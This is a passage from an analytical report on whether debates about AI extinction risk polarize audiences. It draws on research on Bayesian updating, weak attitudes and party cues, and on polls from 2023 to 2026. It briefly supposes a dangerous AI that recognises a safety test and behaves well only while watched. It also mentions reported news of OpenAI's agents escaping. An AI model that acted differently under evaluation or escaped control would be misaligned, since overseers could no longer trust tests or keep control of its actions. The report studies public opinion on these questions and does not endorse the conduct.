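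Researchers would report polarization if they measured opinion before and after the extinction argument, but convergence if they measured it before and after the rebuttal, even though each argument carried the same weight with both listeners. Over a whole debate, the change in the gap depends on which side argued better. If the rebuttal had a ratio of one quarter, the listeners would finish at 33% and 1%, only 32 points apart. To learn whether two camps responded equally, researchers should therefore compare the factor by which each camp's odds changed, as well as the percentages.

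This does not settle Sides's question, because nobody can turn a seven-point scale of support for a flat tax into odds. Andrew Little, another participant in *Conversation Among Critics*, wonders how Bayes' rule could apply to an attitude. The extinction estimate doesn't have this problem because it is already a probability.

Two listeners may still assign different ratios to the same argument. Diana Mutz points out in the same discussion that information may be new to some people and familiar to others. An argument that contains nothing new to a listener has a ratio close to 1 for that listener. This alone could make one camp move further than the other in a mixed audience.

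### How reasonable people can diverge

Differences in trust have larger effects. In a 2019 draft of his book, Coppock imagines climate sceptics who put the chance that climate change is real at 1%. They read a report that the earth is warming. Because they think scientists can write almost anything they like, they believe the report had a 99% chance of appearing if climate change is real and a 98% chance if it is not. Bayes' rule moves them from 1% to 1.01%. This is in the direction of the evidence, but far too small a change for any survey to detect.

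Distrust of a speaker can even reverse the direction in which an argument moves a listener. Suppose two people both put the chance of extinction from AI at 20%, and the head of an AI company then warns that the technology could kill everyone. One assumes that executives would rather not frighten their customers, and so considers the warning three times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. This person's odds rise from 1:4 to 3:4, or 43%. The other suspects that the warning is advertising, which a company would need more if its products were disappointing. This person considers the warning only half as likely if the danger is real, and drops to 11%. The same warning leaves them 32 points apart, although neither wanted a particular answer.

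Background assumptions matter in the same way. Passing a safety test reassures someone who thinks AI systems like the one tested cannot tell a test from real use. Someone who expects a dangerous system to recognize the test and behave well learns very little from the result. Alan Jern, Kai-min Chang and Charles Kemp analysed such cases in *Belief Polarization Is Not Always Irrational* (2014) and showed that two people with opposite beliefs can each become more convinced by the same data without breaking any rule of probability, if they also differ on something else that affects what the data mean.

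Such differences polarize an audience only if they line up with prior views, so that people who already believe in the risk are also the ones who trust the warnings. That seems likely with AI, since few people can estimate the risk of extinction unaided and most probably took their estimate from someone they trusted. More evidence may not resolve the disagreement either. In a theoretical model by Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, which Coppock reviews, people who are uncertain in slightly different ways about how to read the evidence may never agree.

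### Why results alone cannot reveal motives

The biased ratings that Lord and colleagues found might not involve a motive either. In Coppock's second example, climate sceptics believe that only 5% of studies are of high quality, and that a high-quality study would conclude that climate change is real just 1% of the time, while a poor one would do so 95% of the time. From these beliefs, they work out that a study has about a 0.05% chance of being high quality if it concludes that climate change is real, and a 51% chance if it concludes that climate change is a hoax. They would rate the two studies very differently, as the Stanford students did, simply by applying what they already believe.

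It is also hard to infer people's motives from the direction in which their opinions move. Some combination of trust and background belief can make any change, including a backlash, consistent with Bayes' rule. The theory that people follow Bayes' rule becomes testable if we assume that nobody treats evidence for a claim as evidence against it. A clear backlash would refute this restricted version, but people might still be following Bayes' rule with stranger assumptions.

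The theory of motivated reasoning is just as flexible. In most versions, people want both to be accurate and to reach a conclusion they like, so a theorist can explain any result by supposing that one wish outweighed the other. Coppock knows of no experiment that has directly set a person's motive. Experimenters choose what people read and record what they answer, while both theories are about how people get from one to the other.

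The lack of backlash does not prove that people reason impartially. Little argues in *Conversation Among Critics* that a wish to keep one's opinion would often weaken the effect of evidence but would not easily reverse it. He suggests that motivated reasoning may be why groups do not converge.

### Mild messages and captive readers

Critics doubt that these results apply to a heated public argument. In most of these experiments, researchers paid people to read a calm summary or a short article, and many of the participants had no strong feelings about the subject. Someone at a debate on AI may strongly dislike the speaker.

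Guess and Coppock reply that they asked about gun control at the height of a national argument over it, and that they asked about policy opinions as well as facts. They also cite research that found little sign of online participants giving the answers they think researchers want. The minimum wage videos were livelier than an academic summary and changed opinions more. But the gun control experiment is a weaker reply than it seems, because the graphs barely changed either camp's scores on the index of gun policies. It mainly showed that people with heated opinions resisted evidence from both sides. The clearest parallel movement was on the minimum wage, which Guess and Coppock themselves call a "cold" issue.

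Coppock also argues that disliking a message is different from being unmoved by it. In his example, which uses invented numbers, an uncle spends Thanksgiving dinner arguing for a wall on the Mexican border. By dessert, his progressive relative's liking for him has fallen from 90 out of 100 to 8, and support for the wall has fallen from 2 to 1, but support for other border security has risen from 20 to 25. Coppock attributes the drop in support for the wall to its association with people the relative dislikes, an influence his thesis excludes. A listener could likewise leave a debate on AI furious with a speaker but slightly closer to that speaker's view of the risk.

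The objection about attention is harder to answer. Sides says in *Conversation Among Critics* that survey experiments force people to consume information, and that outside them public opinion often does not move in parallel. Polls give mixed evidence on this. According to the 2019 draft of Coppock's book, support for same-sex marriage rose between 2001 and 2017 in all 19 groups that the Pew Research Center tracked. On abortion, Democrats and Republicans held nearly the same average views in the 1970s and 1980s and have since moved far apart, although some of that change may be due to people switching parties.

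Little answers that partisans could drift apart simply because they see different information. Nyhan cites figures showing that, before the 2016 election, only 3% of Americans who read a fact-checked article on an untrustworthy website also read the fact-check. Coppock makes a similar point about the experiments by Taber and Lodge, in which students chose some of their reading, mostly from their own side. Each student might have moved in the direction of what they read, and the two camps would still have separated. When Redlawsk, Civettini and Emmerson randomly assigned the amount of unwelcome information, small amounts had no clear effect, and larger amounts moved people in the direction of that information.

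These experiments are a reasonable guide to how an audience responds at a debate, where people hear both sides, but a poorer guide to the following weeks, when people go back to the sources they prefer. Guess and Coppock also suspect that opinions could diverge where the two sides routinely insult each other, because people may come to distrust whatever an opponent tells them. They left that for others to test, and later experiments have looked for backfire on people's most deeply held views.

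## The case that opinions on AI extinction are too new and weakly held to polarize

According to the weak-attitudes position, most people have no settled opinion on whether AI will wipe out humanity and only put together an answer when someone asks. The hardening and parallel-updating positions both assume that listeners already have a view. If the weak-attitudes position is right, a debate could not harden most people's opinions, and a researcher who divided these people into sceptics and believers would largely be sorting guesses.

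### Strong and weak opinions

Psychologists judge the strength of an attitude by measures such as how certain people are, how much the subject matters to them, how much they know about it and how quickly their opinion comes to mind. An extreme opinion is not necessarily a strong one. Someone who has watched one alarming video may put the chance of AI extinction at 90%, then at 10% after watching a reassuring one, while an engineer who has studied AI for ten years may put it at 20% and be very hard to persuade otherwise.

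Later research has modified psychologists' long-held assumption that almost every persuasion technique works better on weak opinions, according to *Attitude Strength* (2023), a review of the field. The weak-attitudes position depends only on the milder claim that people do not defend opinions they barely hold.

### Answers made up on the spot

The classic evidence is *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), in which the political scientist Philip Converse analysed interviews with the same American voters in 1956, 1958 and 1960. The interviewers asked about public controversies such as school desegregation, foreign aid and the government's role in housing and electric power. On a typical question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had tossed a coin. Converse estimated from voting records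 that the figure for members of Congress would be about 18 in 20.

The voters' answers differed no more from their original ones after four years than after two. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the difference should have grown. Converse proposed instead that the public consisted of two groups, one with fixed opinions and one that answered at random. On this model, 13 matching answers in 20 imply that only six people in 20 had a real opinion. The other 14 were guessing, and half of them happened to give the same answer twice.

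Under the model, anyone who switched sides between the first two interviews must have been guessing, so their answer in the third interview should be unrelated to their answer in the second. The data on housing and electric power fitted this prediction almost perfectly, and Converse concluded that less than 20% of the electorate had a real opinion on the subject. The other questions fitted somewhat less well, which suggested that a few people had really changed their minds.

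Smith (1981), in *Nonattitudes*, reviews the argument by several critics that people may have stable opinions but answer inconsistently because a vague question could mean different things. Converse had tried to rule this out by looking at people who brought up an issue themselves elsewhere in the interview. Their answers to the same questions were much more stable, so the wording worked well enough for people who cared. Smith thinks Converse divided people too sharply into those with opinions and those without, and that they range from having no opinion, through vague leanings, to firm convictions.

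Smith nevertheless finds plenty of evidence that surveys record opinions people do not have. When interviewers offer "don't know" as an answer, the share of people who choose it typically rises by 20 to 25 percentage points. In a survey in Champaign-Urbana, Illinois, 14% to 47% of the people who could not define a term in a question gave an opinion on the question anyway.

### What a debate would do to guesses

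Suppose that 100 people attend a debate on AI. Thirty have settled views, half putting the chance of extinction at 5% and half at 45%. The other 70 choose between those two figures by tossing a coin each time they are asked. A researcher who polls everyone before the debate finds 50 apparent sceptics and 50 apparent believers, 40 points apart. When the researcher polls them again afterwards, the average estimate rises from 5% to 19% among the apparent sceptics and falls from 45% to 31% among the apparent believers. The gap has shrunk to 12 points, although nobody has been persuaded.

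The same guessing could hide real polarization. If the debate pushed the 15 committed sceptics down to 2% and the 15 committed believers up to 48%, the gap between the two apparent camps would still shrink to about 14 points. The researcher would report convergence even though everyone with an opinion had moved further in the direction they already leaned.

People with no opinion probably answer from whatever is on their mind, such as the last speaker's best line or an alarming word in the question, rather than at random. The weak-attitudes position therefore predicts that swapping the order of the speakers will change the result, and that most of the effect will be gone when researchers ask again a few weeks later. The parallel-updating position also allows effects to fade, but it does not explain why the order should matter so much. Both positions predict little polarization, so finding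 none does not show which is right.

Taber and Lodge's results offer some support, since their students with weak opinions on affirmative action did not polarize. But those students had heard of affirmative action for years, and a person who has never thought about a subject might behave differently.

### Early signs of weak opinions about AI

Rethink Priorities surveyed 2,444 American adults in April 2023, a few weeks after the open letter calling for a pause. It estimated that 72% of the public worried little or not at all in daily life about the negative effects of AI. When asked to choose the most likely cause of human extinction from a list, 4% chose AI and 42% chose nuclear war. About 9% thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within ten years, and 22% within 50 years. Rethink Priorities warned that the subject was probably new to most respondents and that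 some answers might be "pseudo-opinions".

In the same month, a YouGov poll of 1,000 Americans found that 46% were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. This is compatible with the 4% who named AI as the most likely cause, because a person can be concerned about several dangers at once. AI ranked fifth of the nine dangers in the YouGov poll, behind nuclear weapons, world war, a pandemic and climate change. A quarter of respondents were concerned about an alien invasion, and one in ten were concerned about all nine dangers.

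Another result is harder to reconcile with considered opinions. Near the start of the poll, before it mentioned any cause, 43% of people said they were concerned about the end of the human race. Later, 46% said they were concerned that AI would cause it, and 66% that nuclear weapons would. Anyone concerned about extinction by nuclear weapons must logically be concerned about extinction, so the first figure should have been at least as high as the others. Evidently many people became concerned only when the question named a cause they could picture.

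Few people in Britain named AI as a likely cause of human extinction when they had to think of the causes themselves. Between 31 July and 2 August 2024, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to write down the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. It estimated that 58% of the public would name climate change, 42% nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction, 37% pandemics, 25% asteroids or other cosmic events, and 9% AI. In an earlier YouGov survey that let people in Britain choose up to three causes from a list, about 17% picked AI.

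Most people in the Rethink Priorities survey named three causes, while people choosing from YouGov's list picked about two on average, so one would expect every cause to score higher in the Rethink Priorities survey. Climate change did, at 58% against 38%, but AI scored lower, at 9% against 17%. Rethink Priorities suggests that people may not think of AI until they see it on a list, or that they think of it but fear it sounds silly. Only the first explanation supports the weak-attitudes position, because people who keep quiet for fear of ridicule may still have firm opinions.

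Some answers also depended heavily on how pollsters asked the question. In January 2023 Monmouth University found that 9% of Americans expected AI to do more good than harm. Three months later Rethink Priorities put the figure at 48%. Monmouth described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which may have brought hostile robots to mind, and Rethink Priorities offered more answers between good and harm. People may also give different extinction estimates with a slider than with a row of buttons.

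But changing the questions did not always make a difference. YouGov had asked a separate sample about AI and extinction earlier that April, right after questions about superhuman intelligence and the proposed pause. Critics complained that those questions had primed people to worry, so the second poll removed one and moved the other. In both polls, 46% were concerned. YouGov also randomly assigned people in the second poll to one of three questions about the pause. Support was 57% when the question gave no arguments, 61% when it mentioned the open letter and its warning of "profound risks", and 60% when it added that critics thought the letter overstated the risks.

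The last of these is a very small case of two-sided exposure, and it barely changed the total. With only about 330 people for each version, YouGov could easily have missed a difference of five points. Steady totals also don't mean that individuals have steady opinions. The totals hardly moved in Converse's interviews either, because voters who switched one way cancelled out those who switched the other. A pollster has to interview the same people again to find out whether they hold an opinion.

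### How much had changed by September 2026

These early polls surveyed a public that had only just encountered the subject. By September 2026, the news had covered the escape of OpenAI's agents and Coxon's warning. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned. Another 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all, so only about 2% gave no answer. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a poll from the same month, most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. They wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

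Most Americans have now considered the danger, and they want something done about it. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports for the polling centre AP-NORC that eight in ten think the government should give priority to keeping AI under human control.

These figures show how widespread concern is, but not how strongly people hold it. An answer of "very concerned" records how alarmed a person feels at the moment of answering. Rethink Priorities noted in 2023 that a question about concern combines how likely people think extinction is, how bad they think it would be and how anxious they are about it. The Quinnipiac question also sets a low bar, because it asks whether AI *could potentially* threaten survival. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 2% could reasonably answer that they are very concerned, since 2% is a large chance of everyone dying.

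A differently worded YouGov question from early 2026 produced a much lower figure than Quinnipiac's, even though it covered any technology, not just AI. YouGov found that 41% of Americans were concerned that a technology would cause the end of the human race, including 14% who were very concerned. The events of the summer may account for part of the gap, but "will cause the end" is also a much stronger phrase than "could potentially threaten". Separating the two effects would require a poll that asks both questions at the same time.

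The timing of the Quinnipiac poll is another problem, because it followed a burst of frightening news. If people without firm opinions repeat whatever they heard last, such news would raise the concern they report. A poll taken after a month of reassuring news would help settle the matter, especially if it included the same people.

There are some signs that opinions about AI in general are forming. In the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), the share of people who gave no answer on AI in education fell from 15% in April 2025 to 9% in March 2026. It also fell from 14% to 11% on whether businesses are open enough about their use of AI, and from 16% to 13% on whether the government regulates AI enough, though these two changes are small enough to be due to chance. Feelings have also become more intense. According to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*,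 the share of Americans who say they are angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026.

Using AI may lead undecided people to form opinions on both sides. In the 2023 YouGov poll, frequent users of AI tools were at least as likely as other Americans to support a pause, more likely to oppose one and much less likely to be unsure. If using AI causes people to form opinions, disagreement could grow as more people use it, even if no one comes to hold an existing view more strongly.

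The 2026 polls do not establish how certain people are, how much the danger matters to them compared with prices or health care, how much they know about the arguments, or whether they would give the same answer a month later. People who consider an issue important do not necessarily know more about it. In a Gallup survey that Smith describes, 65% of those who considered a balanced federal budget very important knew that the budget was not balanced, compared with 85% of those who considered it unimportant. The view that attitudes on AI extinction are weak is less secure than it was in 2023, but the polls have not refuted it.

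### Nanotechnology and the trouble with blank minds

Even if opinions on AI extinction are still weak, a debate could divide people. Before the experiment on gun control and numeracy discussed earlier in this report, Dan Kahan had run one on what happens when people get balanced information about a technology they know almost nothing about. Kahan, Braman and colleagues described it in *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions* (2008) and published it in a journal as *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2009).

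In December 2006, researchers surveyed 1,862 Americans about nanotechnology. Everyone read two neutral sentences explaining that it means working with materials on the scale of atoms and molecules. Of those who received no other information, 53% had heard nothing at all about nanotechnology and 28% had heard just a little. About 350 randomly chosen people also read two paragraphs, in random order. One listed possible benefits, including faster computers, new treatments for disease and cheaper energy. The other listed possible risks, including harm to people who breathe in the particles, damage to the environment and invisible devices that could spy on people. Everyone then said whether the risks or the benefits were greater, on a four-point scale.

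The researchers also measured each person's outlook on society with 30 questions, some about authority and equality and the others about individual freedom and the needs of the group. Kahan and colleagues expected people who value hierarchy and individual freedom to play down a technology's risks, because taking them seriously would justify restrictions on business. They expected people who value equality and community to play up the risks, because such people tend to be suspicious of industry. In the results below, a higher number means a more favourable view of nanotechnology.

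| | No information | Balanced information |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical individualists | 2.65 | 2.81 |
| Egalitarian communitarians | 2.73 | 2.57 |
| Hierarchical communitarians | 2.63 | 2.47 |
| Egalitarian individualists | 2.56 | 2.60 |
| Everyone | 2.66 | 2.65 |

The average was practically the same with and without the information, but the groups were further apart with it. Without it, the first two groups in the table did not differ significantly, and the egalitarian communitarians were if anything slightly more favourable. With it, they were 0.24 points less favourable than the hierarchical individualists. The weak-attitudes position did not predict this split, because hardly any of these people had a view of nanotechnology to defend.

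People who knew little about nanotechnology still had views about business, authority and the environment, and they seem to have used those to judge its risks. This is the weak point in the argument from novelty, because a new subject can arouse old feelings. In *Affect, Values, and Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*, Kahan, Slovic and colleagues note that people readily judge whether the risks of nanotechnology outweigh its benefits despite knowing little about it. The researchers attribute these judgements largely to feeling.

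The result is not very robust, however. The 350 people who read the paragraphs fell into four groups averaging fewer than 90 people, and the shifts were small. The researchers used one-tailed tests, which check for a difference only in the expected direction, so results reach significance more easily. Even so, the widening gap between hierarchical and egalitarian people as a whole was significant only at the 10% level. Republicans and Democrats gave identical average answers without the information and differed by 0.12 points with it, which was not statistically significant.

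The experiment also compared different people instead of following the same people over time, so it cannot show how much any individual's opinion changed. Because the groups did not disagree about nanotechnology to begin with, their divergence is closer to what Kuhn and Lao call articulating a position, and is not attitude polarization in the strict sense.

Whether an AI debate would divide people in this way depends partly on what the speakers talk about. The nanotechnology paragraphs mentioned pollution, privacy and national security, which people already associate with their wider values. The bare claim that a superintelligent machine would resist being switched off has fewer such associations. But debates on AI usually soon move on to regulation, competition with China and the motives of technology companies, on which many listeners already have strong feelings. In the September 2026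 Quinnipiac poll, 45% of Americans said they had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, and another 29% said they did not have much.

In a survey by Kahan and colleagues, 81% of people already familiar with nanotechnology thought its benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 47% of everyone else. The people familiar with it were also less worried about guns, mad cow disease and nuclear power, so they were probably confident about such risks before they learned anything about nanotechnology. People who choose to attend a debate on AI may similarly arrive with a leaning, even if they have never heard the arguments.

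### When first impressions set

Opinions do not stay new. In *Framing, Motivated Reasoning, and Opinions About Emergent Technologies*, James Druckman and Toby Bolsen (2011) used experiments on carbon nanotubes and genetically modified food to study how people form a first opinion of a technology and how they treat later information. Facts influenced first opinions no more than background factors such as people's values did, and adding facts to an argument made it little more persuasive. Once people had formed a clear opinion, it shaped how they judged new facts.

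This suggests that the weak-attitudes and hardening positions may describe the same person at different times. Someone who first hears both cases on the same evening has little prior opinion to defend. But a person who heard Coxon's warning in September may have formed an opinion from that side alone by the time they come across a rebuttal in December, and may judge the rebuttal by it. If so, the order in which people hear the arguments over months could matter more than how well anyone argues in a single debate.

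A whole public takes sides faster when the cue is simpler. Converse found that most Americans could not follow the reasoning that connects one policy with another, but that nearly all learned in 1960 that the Democratic candidate, John F. Kennedy, was Catholic. That fact affected the votes of even the least informed Protestants and Catholics. People with no opinion on how AI systems acquire goals could divide just as fast if they learned that their own side gives one answer and their opponents give the other.

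## The case that party and group loyalty divide people more than arguments do

Proponents of the group-loyalty view accept that most people hold their opinions on AI extinction loosely, but expect those opinions to divide quickly once politicians take sides. Most listeners can't work out for themselves whether a superintelligent machine would resist being switched off, so they rely on people they trust. If this is right, the arguments made at a debate matter less than whose side the speakers seem to be on. An audience could split by party even if everyone in it found the two cases equally well made.

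### How opinions follow leaders

The best-known account of this process is political scientist John Zaller's *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). It starts from much the same premise as the weak-attitudes position, that people rarely have fixed opinions on specific issues. In Zaller's account, they receive messages, accept some of them, and later sample from what they accepted. *John Zaller's RAS Model*, a short summary of the theory, says that people who follow an issue closely receive more messages about it, and that people resist messages that conflict with their political leanings only if they know enough to notice the conflict. When sampling, people answer a survey question by averaging the considerations that come to mind at that moment, according to lecture slides on Zaller's theory from MIT OpenCourseWare (2020).

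Suppose a Democrat and a Republican each hear five warnings about extinction and five rebuttals. If neither party has taken a position, neither listener has a political reason to reject any of the messages, so both accept all ten and end up with an even mixture. Now suppose that Democratic leaders take up the same warnings and Republican leaders the same rebuttals, and that each listener rejects three of the five messages from the other party. The Democrat keeps five warnings and two rebuttals, so about 71% of the messages they accept favour the extinction argument, compared with about 29% for the Republican. A third listener, who pays too little attention to know which party holds which view, still accepts all ten messages and stays in the middle.

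Zaller therefore expects well-informed people to divide the most. The hardening position predicts the same but attributes it to their skill at finding faults in arguments they dislike. In *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out* (2012), Zaller illustrates the pattern with a 2008 survey of registered voters, in which Democrats and Republicans were furthest apart among the best informed. In the most knowledgeable quarter, 84% of those who wanted higher taxes on the rich also wanted few or no limits on abortion, compared with 27% of those who did not want higher taxes. A view on taxes does not logically imply a view on abortion, so Zaller suspects that people take both from leaders they trust. He admits that they may instead reason for themselves from similar values.

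By 2012 Zaller had also changed his mind about where party positions come from. His book had given policy experts a large role, but he had come to think that interest groups, activists and political intellectuals matter more. If he is right, public opinion may depend less on whether LeCun or Yudkowsky has the better argument than on which party's activists adopt the cause. Zaller adds that politicians often choose positions they expect voters to like, so leaders sometimes follow the public. He also cites Gabriel Lenz, who found that people adopt their party's position on an issue but give it little weight when they vote.

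### When a stronger argument stops winning

In Geoffrey Cohen's *Party over policy*, liberal students supported a harsh welfare programme if they believed that Democrats backed it, and conservative students supported a generous one if they believed that Republicans did. But the students had little reason to expect their party to be wrong. Giving people good arguments against their party's position is a harder test of party influence.

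*How Elite Partisan Polarization Affects Public Opinion Formation* (Druckman, Peterson and Slothuus, 2013) reports two experiments, one on drilling for oil and gas and the other on the DREAM Act, a bill to give legal status to some immigrants who had come to the United States illegally as children. Participants read arguments for and against the policy. The researchers had tested beforehand which arguments people found strong and which weak, so they could set a strong argument against a weak one or match two of equal strength.

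They also varied what participants learned about the parties. Some learned nothing. Others read that Republicans tended to favour drilling and Democrats to oppose it, but that the parties were not far apart and each had members on both sides. A third group read about the same party positions, but with the parties sharply divided and little disagreement within each.

When the parties were described as close together, the stronger argument won people over even if their own party took the other side. When the parties were described as far apart, people followed their party even if it had the weaker argument, and they were more confident in the opinions they formed this way. Each party took the same side in both descriptions, so the perceived distance between the parties made the difference. A debate on AI might therefore persuade people in one political climate and do little in another, even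 with the same speakers and arguments.

Both experiments were about what the government should do, so they don't show whether a party's position would change someone's estimate of extinction risk. A Republican might oppose a pause in AI development out of loyalty and still put the chance of extinction at 20%. Drilling and immigration were also familiar political issues, so participants already had some idea of where each party stood.

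Other experiments suggest that party influence has limits. In *The Influence of Partisan Motivated Reasoning on Public Opinion*, Bolsen, Druckman and Cook studied support for an energy law. Party influence depended on whether they had urged participants to form an accurate opinion and whether the law had supporters in both parties. News about division also does not always deepen it. According to *Does Media Coverage of Partisan Polarization Affect Political Attitudes* (2017), people who see reports that ordinary citizens, not politicians, are polarized dislike that division and moderate their own positions on issues, but they also grow more hostile to the other party.

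The group-loyalty position can be true even if arguments persuade everyone equally. Coppock explicitly excludes group influence from his claim that information moves people in parallel. An extinction argument might raise both parties' risk estimates by five points, while news that their leaders disagree pushes those estimates 20 points apart. Guess and Coppock would then be right that arguments move both parties in the same direction, and Zaller would be right that disagreement among leaders divides the public.

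### How liberals and conservatives separated

American opinion on AI extinction had no clear political slant in 2023. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI would cause the end of humanity. The radio station WIOD reported in *Poll* (2023) that in a separate YouGov poll of registered voters that August, 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans believed AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race.

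By September 2026, 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were concerned, according to YouGov. Conservatives had previously been 3 points more concerned than liberals. Nearly all of this 20-point swing came from liberals, whose concern rose 19 points. Concern among conservatives fell by one point, which is too small a change to distinguish from chance in an ordinary poll.

This is partisan sorting. It is not evidence of a backfire effect, because conservatives' concern hardly fell. It also does not fit the usual picture of polarization, because the two groups began with almost the same level of concern and only one group's level changed.

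The figure for conservatives could have stayed steady because alarming news made them more worried while their leaders' position made them less so. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that President Trump opposes slowing AI development because he thinks China would gain an advantage. On the left, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez support a pause in building data centres, according to The Verge. Voters could easily infer from these positions which side worries more about AI, even though neither position is about extinction.

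Ideology is also still a poor guide to what any one person thinks. Among equal numbers of liberals and conservatives who match the September figures, guessing that every liberal was concerned and every conservative was not would be right about 58.5% of the time. Guessing that everybody was concerned would be right 52.5% of the time. In 2023, knowing people's ideology would not have improved the guesses at all. Ideology has begun to matter since then, but most of the disagreement is still within each group.

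### Trust in companies and government

Trust in AI companies has also split along party lines. In the Axios Harris Poll 100, a yearly ranking of the reputations of America's most visible companies, OpenAI scored 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in the edition published in May 2026. The gap also widened for Nvidia, Meta, TikTok and X. Among Republicans, 44% said their opinion of AI had become more positive over the past year, compared with 35% of Democrats. Axios suggests that Trump's embrace of AI may have reassured some Republicans.

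A different survey, Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026), found a reversal. It compares what share of each party, including people who lean towards it, has little or no confidence in two institutions.

| Little or no confidence in | Republicans, 2024 | Republicans, 2026 | Democrats, 2024 | Democrats, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 70% | 61% | 54% | 74% |
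| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 60% | 53% | 59% | 65% |

Republicans went from being 16 points more doubtful about the government than Democrats to being 13 points less doubtful. In between, the White House passed from a Democrat to a Republican, and it is hard to think of a discovery about AI that would have caused this reversal. The reversal need not reflect blind loyalty, since a Democrat who wants strict rules on AI has good reason to expect fewer of them from a president who dislikes regulation.

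Axios reports a gap of only 1 point between Republicans' and Democrats' ratings of Anthropic, which is hard to explain if people simply follow their leaders. Earlier in 2026, the company had infuriated the Trump administration by refusing to lift safeguards against the use of its technology for mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, so one might expect Republicans to rate it far lower than Democrats do. Perhaps Republicans would have rated Anthropic higher than Democrats did, as they do OpenAI, if not for the dispute, or perhaps few people had heard about it.

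Trusting AI companies also does not always mean believing their warnings. Engagious (2026), which tests political messages, found that warnings from the heads of AI companies were fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives, although Republicans now trust the companies more.

### Where the parties still agree

Several surveys have found little or no political divide on the risks of AI. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports an October 2025 survey of 2,519 American adults. Almost equal shares of Democrats, independents and Republicans rated AI's risk to society at one of the top two levels. The shares of Democrats and Republicans who thought AI would be highly beneficial were also within two percentage points of each other. Age divided people more than party did, with 57% of those aged 18 to 25 choosing the top two levels of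 risk, compared with 44% of those aged 65 and over.

In the same month, Clearer Thinking asked Americans about 16 worries, from inequality to the suffering of AI systems. Political alignment had no statistically significant effect on how worried people were overall, although conservatives were slightly less worried about inequality and discrimination. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* reports that similar shares of the two parties were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, but their views on regulation differed.

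These results all date from 2025, before the escape of OpenAI's agents and Coxon's resignation, so they do not contradict the gap that YouGov found later. They do suggest that Trump's return to office was not enough to divide the parties over AI risk. Eom and colleagues surveyed people nearly nine months into his second term, and Republicans were still about as worried as Democrats.

Some of the agreement remained in October 2026, when an AP-NORC poll found that most Democrats and most Republicans thought it important for the government to keep AI under human control and to protect workers. Fortune reported that few Americans thought either party would handle AI better. Republicans gave more weight to economic growth and competition with China, and Democrats to the environment. If people take their opinions from party leaders, the leaders had probably not yet made human control of AI a party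 issue.

Majorities of both parties also want more regulation. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 adults between 17 February and 20 March, and 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans said the government had done too little. ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse* describes the parties as holding this view in roughly equal measure, despite the 24-point gap. It also quotes Matt Levendusky, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, as saying that "the public is waiting to see what politicians will do".

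### Why the gap depends on the question

Whether the parties appear divided on AI may depend largely on which question the pollster chose. The table shows the share of each party that gave the more worried or critical answer.

| Question | Date | Democrats | Republicans | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is AI highly risky for society? | October 2025 | 49% | 47% | 2 points | Eom and colleagues |
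| Are you concerned that a technology will end the human race? | February–March 2026 | 46% | 37% | 9 points | YouGov |
| Do you lack confidence in AI companies? | February 2026 | 65% | 53% | 12 points | Pew Research Center |
| Do you lack confidence in the government to regulate AI? | February 2026 | 74% | 61% | 13 points | Pew Research Center |
| Has the government done too little to regulate AI? | February–March 2026 | 77% | 53% | 24 points | ScienceBlog |
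| Is AI developing too fast? | October 2026 | about 75% | about 50% | about 25 points | Fortune |

Pollsters asked four of these questions within about five weeks in early 2026, and the party gaps still ranged from 9 to 24 points, so the passage of time cannot explain the variation. Chance might explain some of it. YouGov interviewed 2,177 people and the Annenberg center 1,330, so each reached only some hundreds of each party's supporters, and a gap between two groups of that size can easily be off by several points. Chance could therefore explain the difference between gaps of 9 and 12 points, but probably not the difference between 9 and 24.

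The most likely explanation is that each question reminds people of a different, older dispute. When people are asked about regulation, they say what they think of government, which the parties disagreed about long before AI. A question about companies may make them think of rich executives, and one about the speed of development makes them think of China. Neither party favours human extinction. In YouGov's early 2026 survey, Democrats were more concerned than Republicans about technology's effect on the environment, by 36 points, and on economic inequality, by 26. Republicans were more concerned about its effect on moral values, by 75% to 63%.

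The parties divide sharply when a question names politicians. ScienceBlog reports that they were 65 points apart on whether Kamala Harris would have handled AI better than Trump. That was still the smallest gap on any policy in the Annenberg survey, and 24% of people thought the two would have done about the same on AI, compared with 7% on immigration.

The size of a partisan gap can also depend on how strong an answer the poll counts. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI "very serious" in September. The 24-point gap between Democrats and Republicans could mean that Republicans saw little danger, or that many of them called the risks "somewhat serious". A poll that counted everyone who was at all worried might have found the parties much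 closer.

For the same reason, the 9-point party gap from early 2026 and the 17-point gap from September do not show that the divide nearly doubled in half a year. The earlier question covered any technology, and the later figures compare liberals with conservatives instead of Democrats with Republicans. Many supporters of both parties call themselves moderates, and leaving them out usually makes a gap look larger. The comparison between 2023 and 2026 is safer because YouGov reported the same concern for the same two groups.

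### Beliefs about winners and losers

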